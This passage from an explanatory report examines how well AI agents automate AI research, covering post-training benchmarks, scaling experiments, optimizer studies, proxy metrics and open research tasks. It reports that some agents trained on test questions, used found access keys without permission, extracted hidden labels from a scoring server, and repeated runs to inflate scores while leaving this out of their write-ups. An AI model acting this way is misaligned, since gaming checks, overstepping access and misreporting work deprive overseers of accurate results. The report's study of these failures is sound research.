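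| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

Even the gain on the science benchmark probably came mostly from learning the answer format, not science. Guessing would score 25% on that benchmark, and the original models scored below that because they often failed to answer in the required format. Showing the original models a few worked examples, with no training, raised their overall average to 18.1%, which several of the agents failed to beat.

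Agents beat the developers in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's Gemma models to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scores 67%. But the agent only had to raise that one score, while Google needed a model that is good at many things. Lambert argues that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is gaining the last 1% to 3% without damaging other abilities, which PostTrainBench doesn't measure.

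In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 prepared about 203,000 programming examples and began training on them. At the speed it achieved, training would have taken nearly 15 hours, but the agent had only ten, and the job timed out after almost six. It then trained on 20,000 examples and reached 29%, and a last attempt with 30,000 reached 37%. A quick estimate of the training time at the start would have saved the agent more than half of its ten hours.

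Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a model that its developers had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to detect rule violations and gave each flagged run the original model's score.

### How agents search

Li and colleagues, whose kernel results appeared earlier, studied agents' behavior more closely than most benchmarks do. Seven models each attempted 36 tasks three times, for 756 runs of up to 12 hours each. The agents rarely had trouble producing working code. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored at least 0.88 for turning its proposed changes into valid results. The models scored lower, from 0.47 to 0.61, for finding good directions early.

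Seven of the tasks involved developing models, which makes them the closest to work on training recipes. Agents almost always produced code that ran, but they were worse here than in any other category at keeping their gains and recovering from changes that lowered the score.

Models also differed in how long they kept improving their scores. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 12 rounds of changes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged between two and three. Gemini's first scored version typically reached 84% of its eventual best score, and its later changes closed only 17% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. Claude's first scored version reached 53% of its eventual best, and its later changes closed 53% of the remaining distance. An agent that stops early can appear to have run out of ideas when it has tried very few changes.

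Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 sort 252 solutions into eight categories, using the best of each model's three attempts at each task. People checked every solution it marked as new. Most often, the agents combined several established techniques (111 solutions). Only three solutions (1.2%) took a new approach, while 16 (6.3%) exploited a weakness in the evaluation. The new approaches came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0, not from the two highest-scoring models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

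The tasks rewarded higher scores, not originality, so these numbers don't mean the agents failed. Most speedrun records also reuse or adapt existing ideas. But given these results, it is risky to assume that an agent will invent a method whenever the established ones run out.

### The drift toward small refinements

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, a 2026 conference paper on robot navigation, reports that automatic research loops tend to drift toward small gains on their metric and stop testing the hypotheses behind the experiments. Its system records a prediction before each experiment and the outcome afterward, and the agents can't rewrite these records. Only one component, which stores the user's research preferences, makes subjective judgments. The system identified a bottleneck that the researchers had overlooked and disproved one of its own hypotheses.

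The keep-or-discard rule explains part of the drift because, as with kernels, a better design may start out worse than the tuned version and so be discarded. When Li and colleagues restarted agents halfway through a task with the same code but no record of earlier work, the next version was worse on average for six of the seven models. But in some cases the record had added to the problem by preserving a false conclusion or keeping the agent close to a mediocre solution.

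Better instructions can help. Li and colleagues had Opus 4.8 improve the software around another model. Among other changes, Opus added a reminder after every five saved changes to consider whether progress had stalled and a larger change was worth trying. On one task, the agent then rewrote a Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, borrow from Bayesian optimization instead. Their system sorts research ideas into groups, ranks them by the evidence so far and divides experiments between promising groups and neglected ones. It also checks whether the code carries out the idea being tested. On ten tasks from the collection Li and colleagues used, it beat the best earlier system by 1.6 percentage points on one group of tasks and 4.9 on the other. The gains are modest, but they show that agents can help choose a research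 direction, at least when a program scores the result.

### What people still decide

People still choose the search space. Agents have made this easier because a person can let them edit a whole program without listing the possible changes. But the parts an agent can't edit can matter more than the parts it can, as the dataset did for nanochat. The evaluation still has to be off limits, because an agent that can edit it can change its own score.

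The length of each trial also influences which changes win. A method that learns quickly for five minutes may level off later and fall behind one that started slowly. Longer trials reduce this risk, but an agent can run fewer of them. In two days on one GPU, it can complete 576 five-minute runs or 48 one-hour runs. The five-minute results alone don't show whether the longer runs would have ranked the candidates differently.

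Somebody also has to choose a metric and notice when it stops working. When Karpathy trained the same nanochat recipe seven times, the combined test score ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2. The loss varies less between runs, so it is better for detecting small gains, but losses from before and after the change of dataset can't be compared. Karpathy may also reject a faster recipe if its code is too complicated or the change doesn't work for models of other depths.

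A fixed time limit can end a search automatically, but the person who sets it has to guess when further gains will no longer be worth the compute. After the first round of autoresearch, Karpathy thought he could probably have trained for slightly less time and still matched GPT-2, but he decided the gain was too small to pursue.

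## Do gains on a cheap metric carry over to a frontier model?

Karpathy's 20 changes also helped a model with twice as many layers as the one the agent had tuned. A frontier model is thousands of times larger than either, and people want it to write code and answer questions, not to predict web pages. A change that lowers a small model's loss matters for a frontier model only if it meets three conditions: it also lowers the large model's loss, the lower loss improves scores on tests of ability even after post-training, and the higher scores make the model more useful. If each condition held for 80% of changes, independently of the others, only about half of all changes would meet all three.

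### Testing an idea at rising sizes

Labs use a ladder of model sizes to check whether gains on a small model carry over to larger ones. Researchers test many candidates on a small model, try the best ones on a model that needs perhaps ten times the compute, and repeat. Testing 1,000 candidates at the first size, 100 at the second and 10 at the third would then use the same total compute at each size. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the company's version as "a hill-climbing machine", with a framework for pretraining decisions that focuses on scaling.

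The ladder can pick the wrong method, as in this invented example:

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss with method A | Loss with method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.400 | 3.500 | A |
| 10 | 3.080 | 3.126 | A |
| 100 | 2.824 | 2.834 | A |
| 1,000 | 2.619 | 2.607 | B |
| 1,000,000 | 2.219 | 2.183 | B |

Both losses approach a floor of 1.8. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces A's distance from the floor by 20% and B's by 22%. A has the lower loss at 100, so a lab that stopped testing there would choose A. At the largest size, it would then need about 2.6 times as much compute to match B.

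A more careful lab would notice that A's lead shrinks at every step. If it fitted a trend to the first three rows, it would expect B to overtake A at about 250 times the scale of the smallest run. But if chance had raised B's third loss by 0.02, the same calculation would put the crossover at more than 4,000 times. The lab would also have to keep testing B after it did worse than A in the first comparison, or it wouldn't see the trend.

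### How much past progress depended on scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the algorithms responsible. They started with a small transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, and removed its modern components one at a time. Most components had improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design, multiply to 21.7 times, but the measured total was only 7.9 times. Gains can therefore overlap a good deal, even when researchers have measured each one correctly.

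Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. To reach an easy loss target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gives these estimates:

| Source of the gain | Estimated multiplier in 2023 |
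|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352x |
| Better division of compute between model size and text | 3.7x |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6x |

The total is about 3,360x, and the first two rows account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all the modern components in the first experiment belong to the third row.

The 352x figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain even if the difference between the two trends is 25% larger or smaller than they measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading of the result, that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because labs were scaling up. With less compute, they might have found more algorithms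 that help small models.

Small experiments would still have picked the transformer, because it won at every size that Gundlach and colleagues report, but they would have understated its value. The second row is more worrying. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from experiments that labs should put most extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. Labs followed this rule and trained several large models on too little text, until Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models.

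### Optimizers that lose their lead

METR expects speedrun ideas to carry over if their benefit grows with scale, and suggests Muon as an example, but the evidence on Muon is mixed.

The most careful comparison comes from Marin, an open project that trains language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They first tuned every optimizer on small models, changing one setting at a time until no change helped noticeably. For the settings whose best values depend on model size, they then fitted formulas to predict those values for the largest model. They checked the AdamW prediction with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found.

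The best alternatives to AdamW were up to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. A 1.4x speedup saves 29% of the training compute, while a 1.1x speedup saves 9%. Wen and colleagues predict from this trend that Muon, one of the alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, at least when trained on the usual amount of text for that size.

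They also found strong support for Jordan's complaint about weak baselines. Many papers had compared a new optimizer with AdamW at the settings OpenAI used for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, which is as large as the speedup claimed for most of the new optimizers.

Other researchers dispute that the advantage has to shrink. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon and similar optimizers keep their lead when researchers adjust the settings properly for each model size. A sequel to the Marin study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again finds a speedup of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. But a modified version is 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grows with longer training.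 At 8 billion parameters, the modified version reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though both runs used hand-picked settings, so poor tuning may explain some of the difference.

*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines another change to Muon, an adjustment to its weight decay. At small scale, tuning the baseline equally carefully removed about 90% of the reported gain. The remaining gain grew from about 10% to 21% of the original gain as the model became eight times as large. A small experiment can therefore greatly overstate a method's benefit without showing that the benefit grows with model size.

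The ranking of optimizers also depends on whether researchers compare them by training data or by training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW won on wall-clock time for language models because Muon's calculations took over half of the training time. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which tested image models, Muon's advantage per training step held from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but its slower steps offset part or all of it. According to Wen and colleagues, a good implementation can keep the extra computation below 10%, so faster kernels could change which optimizer wins.

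DeepSeek, like the developers of Kimi K2 before it, has trained a very large model with Muon, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Both companies presumably saw an advantage in their own tests, but outsiders can't tell how large the advantage is without a matching AdamW run at full size.

### When small experiments work

Lourie, Cho and colleagues at Meta and New York University (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that researchers have blamed the size of small models for problems caused by poor tuning. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many random combinations of settings, and tried to predict the losses of larger ones. With four combinations per size, they could see no trend. With 64, the trend was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

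Small models need this many trials because they are unusually sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If you try four combinations on the smaller model, there is about a 72% chance that none comes close. A comparison between two methods then depends mostly on which happened to get better settings.

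Researchers can run hundreds of trials at these sizes. When they increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, compute grows with the square of that size, so one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or about 65,000 at 4 million. Agents are well suited to this work because every trial ends in a score and the search depends more on persistence than insight.

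Lourie and colleagues applied their method to an old question about transformers, whether to place a component called normalization before or after each layer's main calculation. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". The new experiments reached the same answer with about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion parameters. That answer took some judgment, because the fitted trends implied that "after" would eventually reach a lower loss at sizes beyond those tested if each design could have its own loss floor, but not if both had the same floor. Small models are still far from the floor, so their losses reveal little about where it is. Lourie and colleagues preferred "before" because it was easier to tune and scaled better within the range they had measured.

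They therefore warn against simply extending two trends and choosing the lower one. Marin's forecasts give some reason to be more optimistic. *About Delphi* reports that Marin predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using runs with at most a 300th of the compute, and published the prediction before training. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes another forecast, a loss of 2.252 for a 129-billion-parameter model, and the finished model's loss was lower.

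An error of 0.2% on a loss of 2.25 is about 0.005. With forecasts that accurate, a lab could easily choose between methods A and B above, whose losses differ by 0.036 at the largest size, but not between two methods whose losses differ by 0.003. Marin also forecast the result of a recipe it had already studied at many sizes, which is easier than predicting how a new method will scale.

### What Marin measured and what it decided

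Marin's public records show how a training team makes its choices, including those that no experiment settled.

| Choice | How Marin made it |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer for the 8B model | Compared three and took the one with the lowest loss in bits per byte |
| Size and number of layers in the 8B model | Copied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B |
| Learning rate for the Delphi models | Applied a rule for carrying settings from small runs to large ones |
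| Batch size for the 32B model | Changed it to suit the chips available |
| Whether to continue the 32B run after sudden jumps in loss | Weighed conflicting advice and carried on |

The learning-rate rule is a good example of a measured decision. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, it includes a factor of (*T*₀/*T*)^0.3, where *T* is the number of training tokens and *T*₀ is the number in a reference run. Training on ten times as many tokens therefore roughly halves the rate.

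Copying Llama's design saved Marin many experiments, but Marin had to rely on Meta's decisions without knowing which of them Meta had tested. Changes to the batch size had more to do with available hardware than with research. The 32B run began with 8,192 sequences per step on four groups of chips. When only three groups were available, the team switched to 7,680, which divides evenly by three, and later returned to 8,192.

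The jumps in loss were harder to deal with. They occurred much more often than in the 8B run or in trials of a 70B model, so the team could not have predicted them from either. Marin asked other researchers for advice, and some thought the run was doomed while others thought the jumps looked acceptable. The team could measure the loss at every step, but it had no second 32B run from which to learn what would happen if it waited. It continued for about 70,000 steps, and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) records later restarts and changes to the model's design. The post also says that a single person kept the run going on most days, so a few hours of one person's judgment may have decided how the team used months of chip time.

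### From lower loss to better abilities

The second link holds surprisingly well when models train on the same data. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that such models have about the same abilities after pretraining if they have the same loss, even if their sizes, designs and settings differ. Lourie and colleagues confirmed this for their two transformer designs on several simple tests. A lab can therefore compare two designs by loss alone. Predicting their test scores is much harder. In earlier work, Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

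The condition rules out comparisons between datasets, though better data may be the source of the largest gains. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* finds that, in small-scale experiments, improvements in training data since 2019 contributed more than changes in model design since GPT-2. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also argues that better data may explain most software progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data lower, at no more than 3 times. If the higher estimates are right, loss is least reliable for choosing training data, which is the choice that matters most. Researchers have to compare datasets on tests of ability instead, and small models do badly on many of these tests whatever data they trained on.

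A small improvement in loss can also fail to raise test scores. Wen and colleagues trained one 1.2-billion-parameter model with Muon and another with AdamW, each on 193 billion tokens. The Muon model had the lower loss but averaged 66.98% on ten tests, against 67.15% for the AdamW model. The difference is too small to favor AdamW, but the tests show no sign of a benefit from Muon.

Post-training can even reverse which optimizer does better. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models pretrained with each optimizer on specific tasks. After fine-tuning, Muon's models did better when pretraining had used little text, but AdamW's did better when it had used enough. Larger models reached the reversal with less text per parameter. The paper suggests that fine-tuning disturbs a model's predictions, and that a prediction withstands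 this better if the right token's score is far above the others, relative to how widely the others spread. AdamW's models have the larger relative margin when pretraining uses a lot of text. Frontier labs post-train every model they release, so comparing optimizers only by pretraining loss may favor the wrong one.

### Many measures at once

A released model has to do many things well, and training it for one can make it worse at another. This is why Lambert considers the last few percent of performance the hardest part of post-training. In Interconnects, Lambert adds that the best researchers improve many metrics together, which is a very different skill from improving one.

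Suppose a lab tracks 30 test scores and investigates any drop large enough that chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. If the scores vary independently, a harmless change still has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of showing at least one such drop. Repeating the tests helps show whether the drop is real, but if it is, someone still has to decide whether the improvement elsewhere outweighs it.

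If the lab combines the 30 scores into one total for an agent to improve, the weights determine which changes count as improvements. A change that raises mathematics by 3 points and lowers writing by 2 raises the total if both have equal weight, but lowers it if writing counts double. No experiment can determine the right weights, because they depend on what kind of model the lab wants. A change can also harm a quality that the lab doesn't yet test for. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert recalls the update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and doubts that AI models can monitor such qualities.

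Lambert also describes an unexpected gain from post-training an open model called Tülu 3. Researchers added a small dataset to teach the model to follow instructions, and its mathematics and reasoning improved too. Lambert calls this a lucky find rather than the result of optimizing a metric. An agent that measured every score after every change might also have found it, but only if it had a reason to try that dataset.

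### From passing tests to being useful

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the last link for computer code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with automated tests that check whether an agent's code change solves each problem. METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they normally would. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

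The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% as a perfect result, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

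Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which better instructions might fix. Others broke other code or failed to solve the problem, so the tests had missed functional errors. The gap between the two scores also seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but METR considers this evidence weak. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

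Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests for one particular solution, so the tests reject other correct ones. This affected only one of 27 problems in METR's sample.

Labs weaken the link further by training for the tests, which raises scores faster than the abilities the tests are supposed to measure. Lambert reports that labs pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to popular benchmarks.

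### An autoresearch loop and 300 judges

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* compares a loop's metric directly with people's preferences. Prolific recruits people for studies and sells human ratings of AI models, so it has an interest in the answer. It used Karpathy's autoresearch with Claude Opus 4.7 to post-train a model with 360 million parameters on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the answer in each pair that GPT-4 had judged better. The metric was how often the trained model agreed with GPT-4 on new pairs, and the untrained model scores 0.5 by definition.

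In 8 hours, the agent tried 50 experiments, five of which failed to start. Its final recipe scored 0.492, slightly worse than no training. It had once reached 0.508 but could not repeat the result. A researcher then spent about five minutes guiding the same model in a conversation, asking it to review the experiments and propose something new. Within minutes, the model suggested training only a small set of added parameters and using only pairs with a clear winner.

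Next, 305 people made 1,507 comparisons between answers from the untrained model and four trained ones.

| Recipe | Metric | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.464 | 52.7% |
| Agent alone | 0.492 | 52.1% |
| After the conversation | 0.628 | 66.4% |
| Same, with twice the rank of added parameters | 0.648 | 59.7% |

Prolific reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the metric and people's overall ranking of the four recipes. With only four recipes, this means the two rankings are the same except that two adjacent recipes are swapped. A random order would do at least as well one time in six. The swapped recipes are the top two, and in direct comparisons people hardly distinguished them, choosing the one with the higher metric 52.1% of the time. The evidence that the metric picked the wrong winner is therefore weak.

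It's much clearer that the metric detected the one large improvement, from 0.492 to 0.628, which people noticed too. The agent didn't find this improvement because it never tried the small set of added parameters, though it had noted early on that it should. This was a single run, and Prolific did not test whether an automatic reminder would have worked as well as the researcher did.

The metric also agreed with people more often on some kinds of answers than on others. Prolific's *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* finds that people preferred the lower-scoring model's answer in 29% of cases for personal advice, but in 60% for emotional messages. GPT-4 tends to favor long, structured answers, which suit advice better than emotional messages.

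### The price of correcting a proxy

An imperfect metric can still drive most of the research. Prolific considers its metric a good signal for searching, and Lourie and colleagues recommend small models despite the limits they found. A lab can let agents improve a proxy and occasionally check whether the real goal has improved too.

A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose that the true gains of candidate changes vary around zero with standard deviation σ, that the proxy's errors vary with standard deviation τ, and that both follow normal distributions. A change with a measured gain of *g* then has an expected true gain of

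*g* × σ² / (σ² + τ²)

If σ and τ are equal, half of the measured gain is real, and choosing the best-scoring changes still makes steady progress. The formula fails for reward hacking, where a few changes have enormous errors and an agent searching for high scores is especially likely to find them. Occasional checks are most valuable for catching these changes.

The costs of these checks differ enormously:

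| Problem | Correction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky reading | Repeat the small run | About 10 minutes of chip time in Prolific's loop |
| A search stuck in one place | Ask the agent to review its work | 5 minutes of a researcher's time |
| A gain that shrinks with scale | Train a model with 1 billion parameters | As much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million |
| Harm to other abilities | Post-train the model and run all the tests | A post-training run, and time to interpret the scores |
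| Code that passes tests but isn't good enough | Have a maintainer review it | Expert time for every change |
| A preference score that has drifted from people's taste | Ask people to compare answers | 1,507 judgments for five models |

At two minutes per judgment and $15 an hour, the judgments would cost about $750, which is trivial for a lab. Large training runs cost far more. Suppose agents find 20 promising changes on a small model at $5,000 each, and a large test costs $500,000. Testing each change separately would cost $10 million. Testing all 20 together would bring the total, including the cost of finding them, to $600,000, or $30,000 per change. But if one harmful change makes the group do badly, finding it by repeatedly splitting the group in half could take five more tests and another $2.5 million.

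Even if the first large test succeeds, it takes 83% of the money, and the agents' hill-climbing takes 17%. So a cheap metric can guide nearly every experiment in a project but account for only a small part of its compute. The large test also becomes less informative each time researchers use it to choose between changes, because some of the changes they choose will just happen to suit that test. Labs therefore have to pay for new tests as well as for rerunning the old ones.

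## How do AI agents do when the question is open or the method must be new?

In the experiments described so far, people chose the problem, supplied a metric and usually gave the agent a working solution to improve. Other experiments leave more of this to the agent. Some keep the metric but require a new method. Others have no metric, so people read the finished work and judge its quality.

### An open problem with a fast metric

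People may one day have to supervise AI models more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, known as weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak model label training examples for a stronger one. For example, the weak model might mark the better of two answers to a chat prompt. It gets many labels wrong, so a strong model that learns to copy its labels exactly will do no better than the weak model. Researchers look for training methods that let the strong model do better without access to the correct labels.

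Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a project at Anthropic, published in April 2026, in which nine agents worked on this problem. Their metric was the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The student is the strong model, and the ceiling is the accuracy it reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 64.6% of the time has recovered 23% of the 20-point gap, and one at 79.4% has recovered 97%.

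Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these recovered 23% of the gap. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then recovered 97% in five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in compute and model credits, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. They proposed their own ideas, designed and ran the experiments, and shared findings and code with each other. They sent their predictions to a server that returned only the score.

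One of the agents' methods recovered 68% of the gap by training the strong model first on the half of the examples with the highest teacher confidence, and then on all of them at half the learning rate. Another recovered 78% by estimating how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, combining this estimate with the strong model's own prediction about the two answers, and training on the corrected labels.

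The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two human researchers. They only tuned existing methods, and if they worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test data. But the best method still worked when Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied it to other kinds of data, changing only its settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, where the human result was half as high. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made results on code worse.

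Besides the problem and the metric, people gave each agent a different starting direction, such as changing the weight of the training examples or studying the model's internal workings. Without these hints, the agents all settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had, which means less than 69%. The hints were deliberately vague, so people added a great deal with little effort. More detailed direction made the agents do worse. When they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, they committed to full experiments before checking whether an idea was plausible.

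Several agents cheated. One ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was usually correct. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Agents also extracted correct labels from the server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, despite working hard to make the tests difficult to cheat. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about 10 in hundreds of hours, which would have made hill-climbing nearly impossible.

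The result also did not carry over cleanly to a production model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training infrastructure, and it improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance. The method relies on the strong model's own judgments of the answers, which were too weak on Anthropic's data to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that better prompting would have helped. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but it had recovered 78% of the gap, while the best method had recovered 97%. The best method has apparently not been tested at this scale.

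Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. This is plausible here, since the strong model had only 4 billion parameters and each training run took less than two hours, but much less plausible for choices that need a large training run to test. Anthropic also says the problem it chose was "unusually well-suited to automation" because success had a single objective measure.

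In a follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, including deception and excessive flattery. The agents chose both the training method and the data. The metric was harder to satisfy this time because they had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten behaviors. For deception, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and beat ideas from experienced researchers. These results suggest that agents can satisfy several metrics at once, at least when somebody has already built good benchmarks for the behavior.

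### A metric, but no known method

In the weak-to-strong project, nobody knew how well a good research team would have done with more time. Epoch AI's InnovationEval avoids this problem by comparing the agent's method with a successful human invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) explains that the agent has to discover a new training method that improves a model as much as a method from a recent paper the agent has never seen. The first version uses Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) as the human method. SDPO is a post-training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

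Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth $6,000 at $2 an hour. Neither agent had internet access. Fable 5 found no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods it had access to, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye reduce the figure to 15% when they count only legitimate improvements and compare the methods after similar training time.

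The agents' own write-ups gave a much better impression. When both agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best result, much as Claude Mythos Preview had done with its kernel timings. Both recognized in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described in detail new mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the existing work the agents had built on.

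Epoch AI's staff therefore had to check every result. As with kernels, a program could remove most of the inflated gain by rerunning each final method. Novelty is harder to check automatically, because a reviewer has to know the earlier methods and decide whether the new one differs in a way that matters.

While Epoch AI was preparing the results, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and so didn't have to invent the method. They still didn't match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing it. Its write-up didn't mention this, although the model had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it fell short too.

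Fable 5.1's attempt shows especially clearly why a metric is not enough. The metric correctly showed that the new version was no better than the baseline. But a bad result can come from a faulty implementation as well as a bad idea, as one of Owen's participants warned in 2024. Since SDPO does work, the right response was to look for a mistake in the implementation.

The agents could also make only a few attempts. If one post-training run takes 80 GPU-hours, for example, 3,000 GPU-hours are enough for only 37 runs, including repeats and tuning, so an agent has to choose carefully what to try. The weak-to-strong agents didn't have to be nearly as selective, because their runs were short and nine agents were searching at once.

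InnovationEval has covered only one invention so far, SDPO, and it sets a high standard. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had succeeded, while most attempts to invent a training method presumably fail, even when good researchers make them. The agents' failure shows that they can't reliably match a published success for a few thousand dollars, but not that an average researcher would have done better with the same 3,000 GPU-hours. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may also help explain that model's result.

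Older results were also poor. On *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which uses seven research competitions that require new methods, the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between a baseline and the top human entry. The tasks are too different to compare that figure with InnovationEval's 15%, but Owen and Bye believe recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. *MLRC-Bench* also found that an AI judge's rating of an idea's innovativeness did not match the idea's performance, so replacing the metric with an AI judge would not have helped much.

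### A research question with no metric

In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents questions whose answers no program could score. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent researches the main question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper. People who worked on the original then grade the result. The agent can't have seen the answer, and the graders have spent months thinking about the same question.

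The agents' questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each trait by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, and they did not hint at promising approaches.

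The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits for each paper, additional GPU credits, and internet access. They could start other agents to help, and could send their drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agents did the engineering without human help, except when the software around the model had problems. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This was better than expected, as 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders were also impressed by the agents' literature reviews, and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

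But the graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personality traits a 2 and the paper on the detector a 1. Their criticisms were mostly about research judgment. Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the agents' records:

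| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what makes research good enough | Both agents relied on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets |
| Uncreative responses to setbacks | After critical reviews, they narrowed their claims and added caveats |
| Not starting over after a dead end | One agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried another, with more than 100 hours left |
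| Poor use of time and money | Both agents spent less than half of their model credits |
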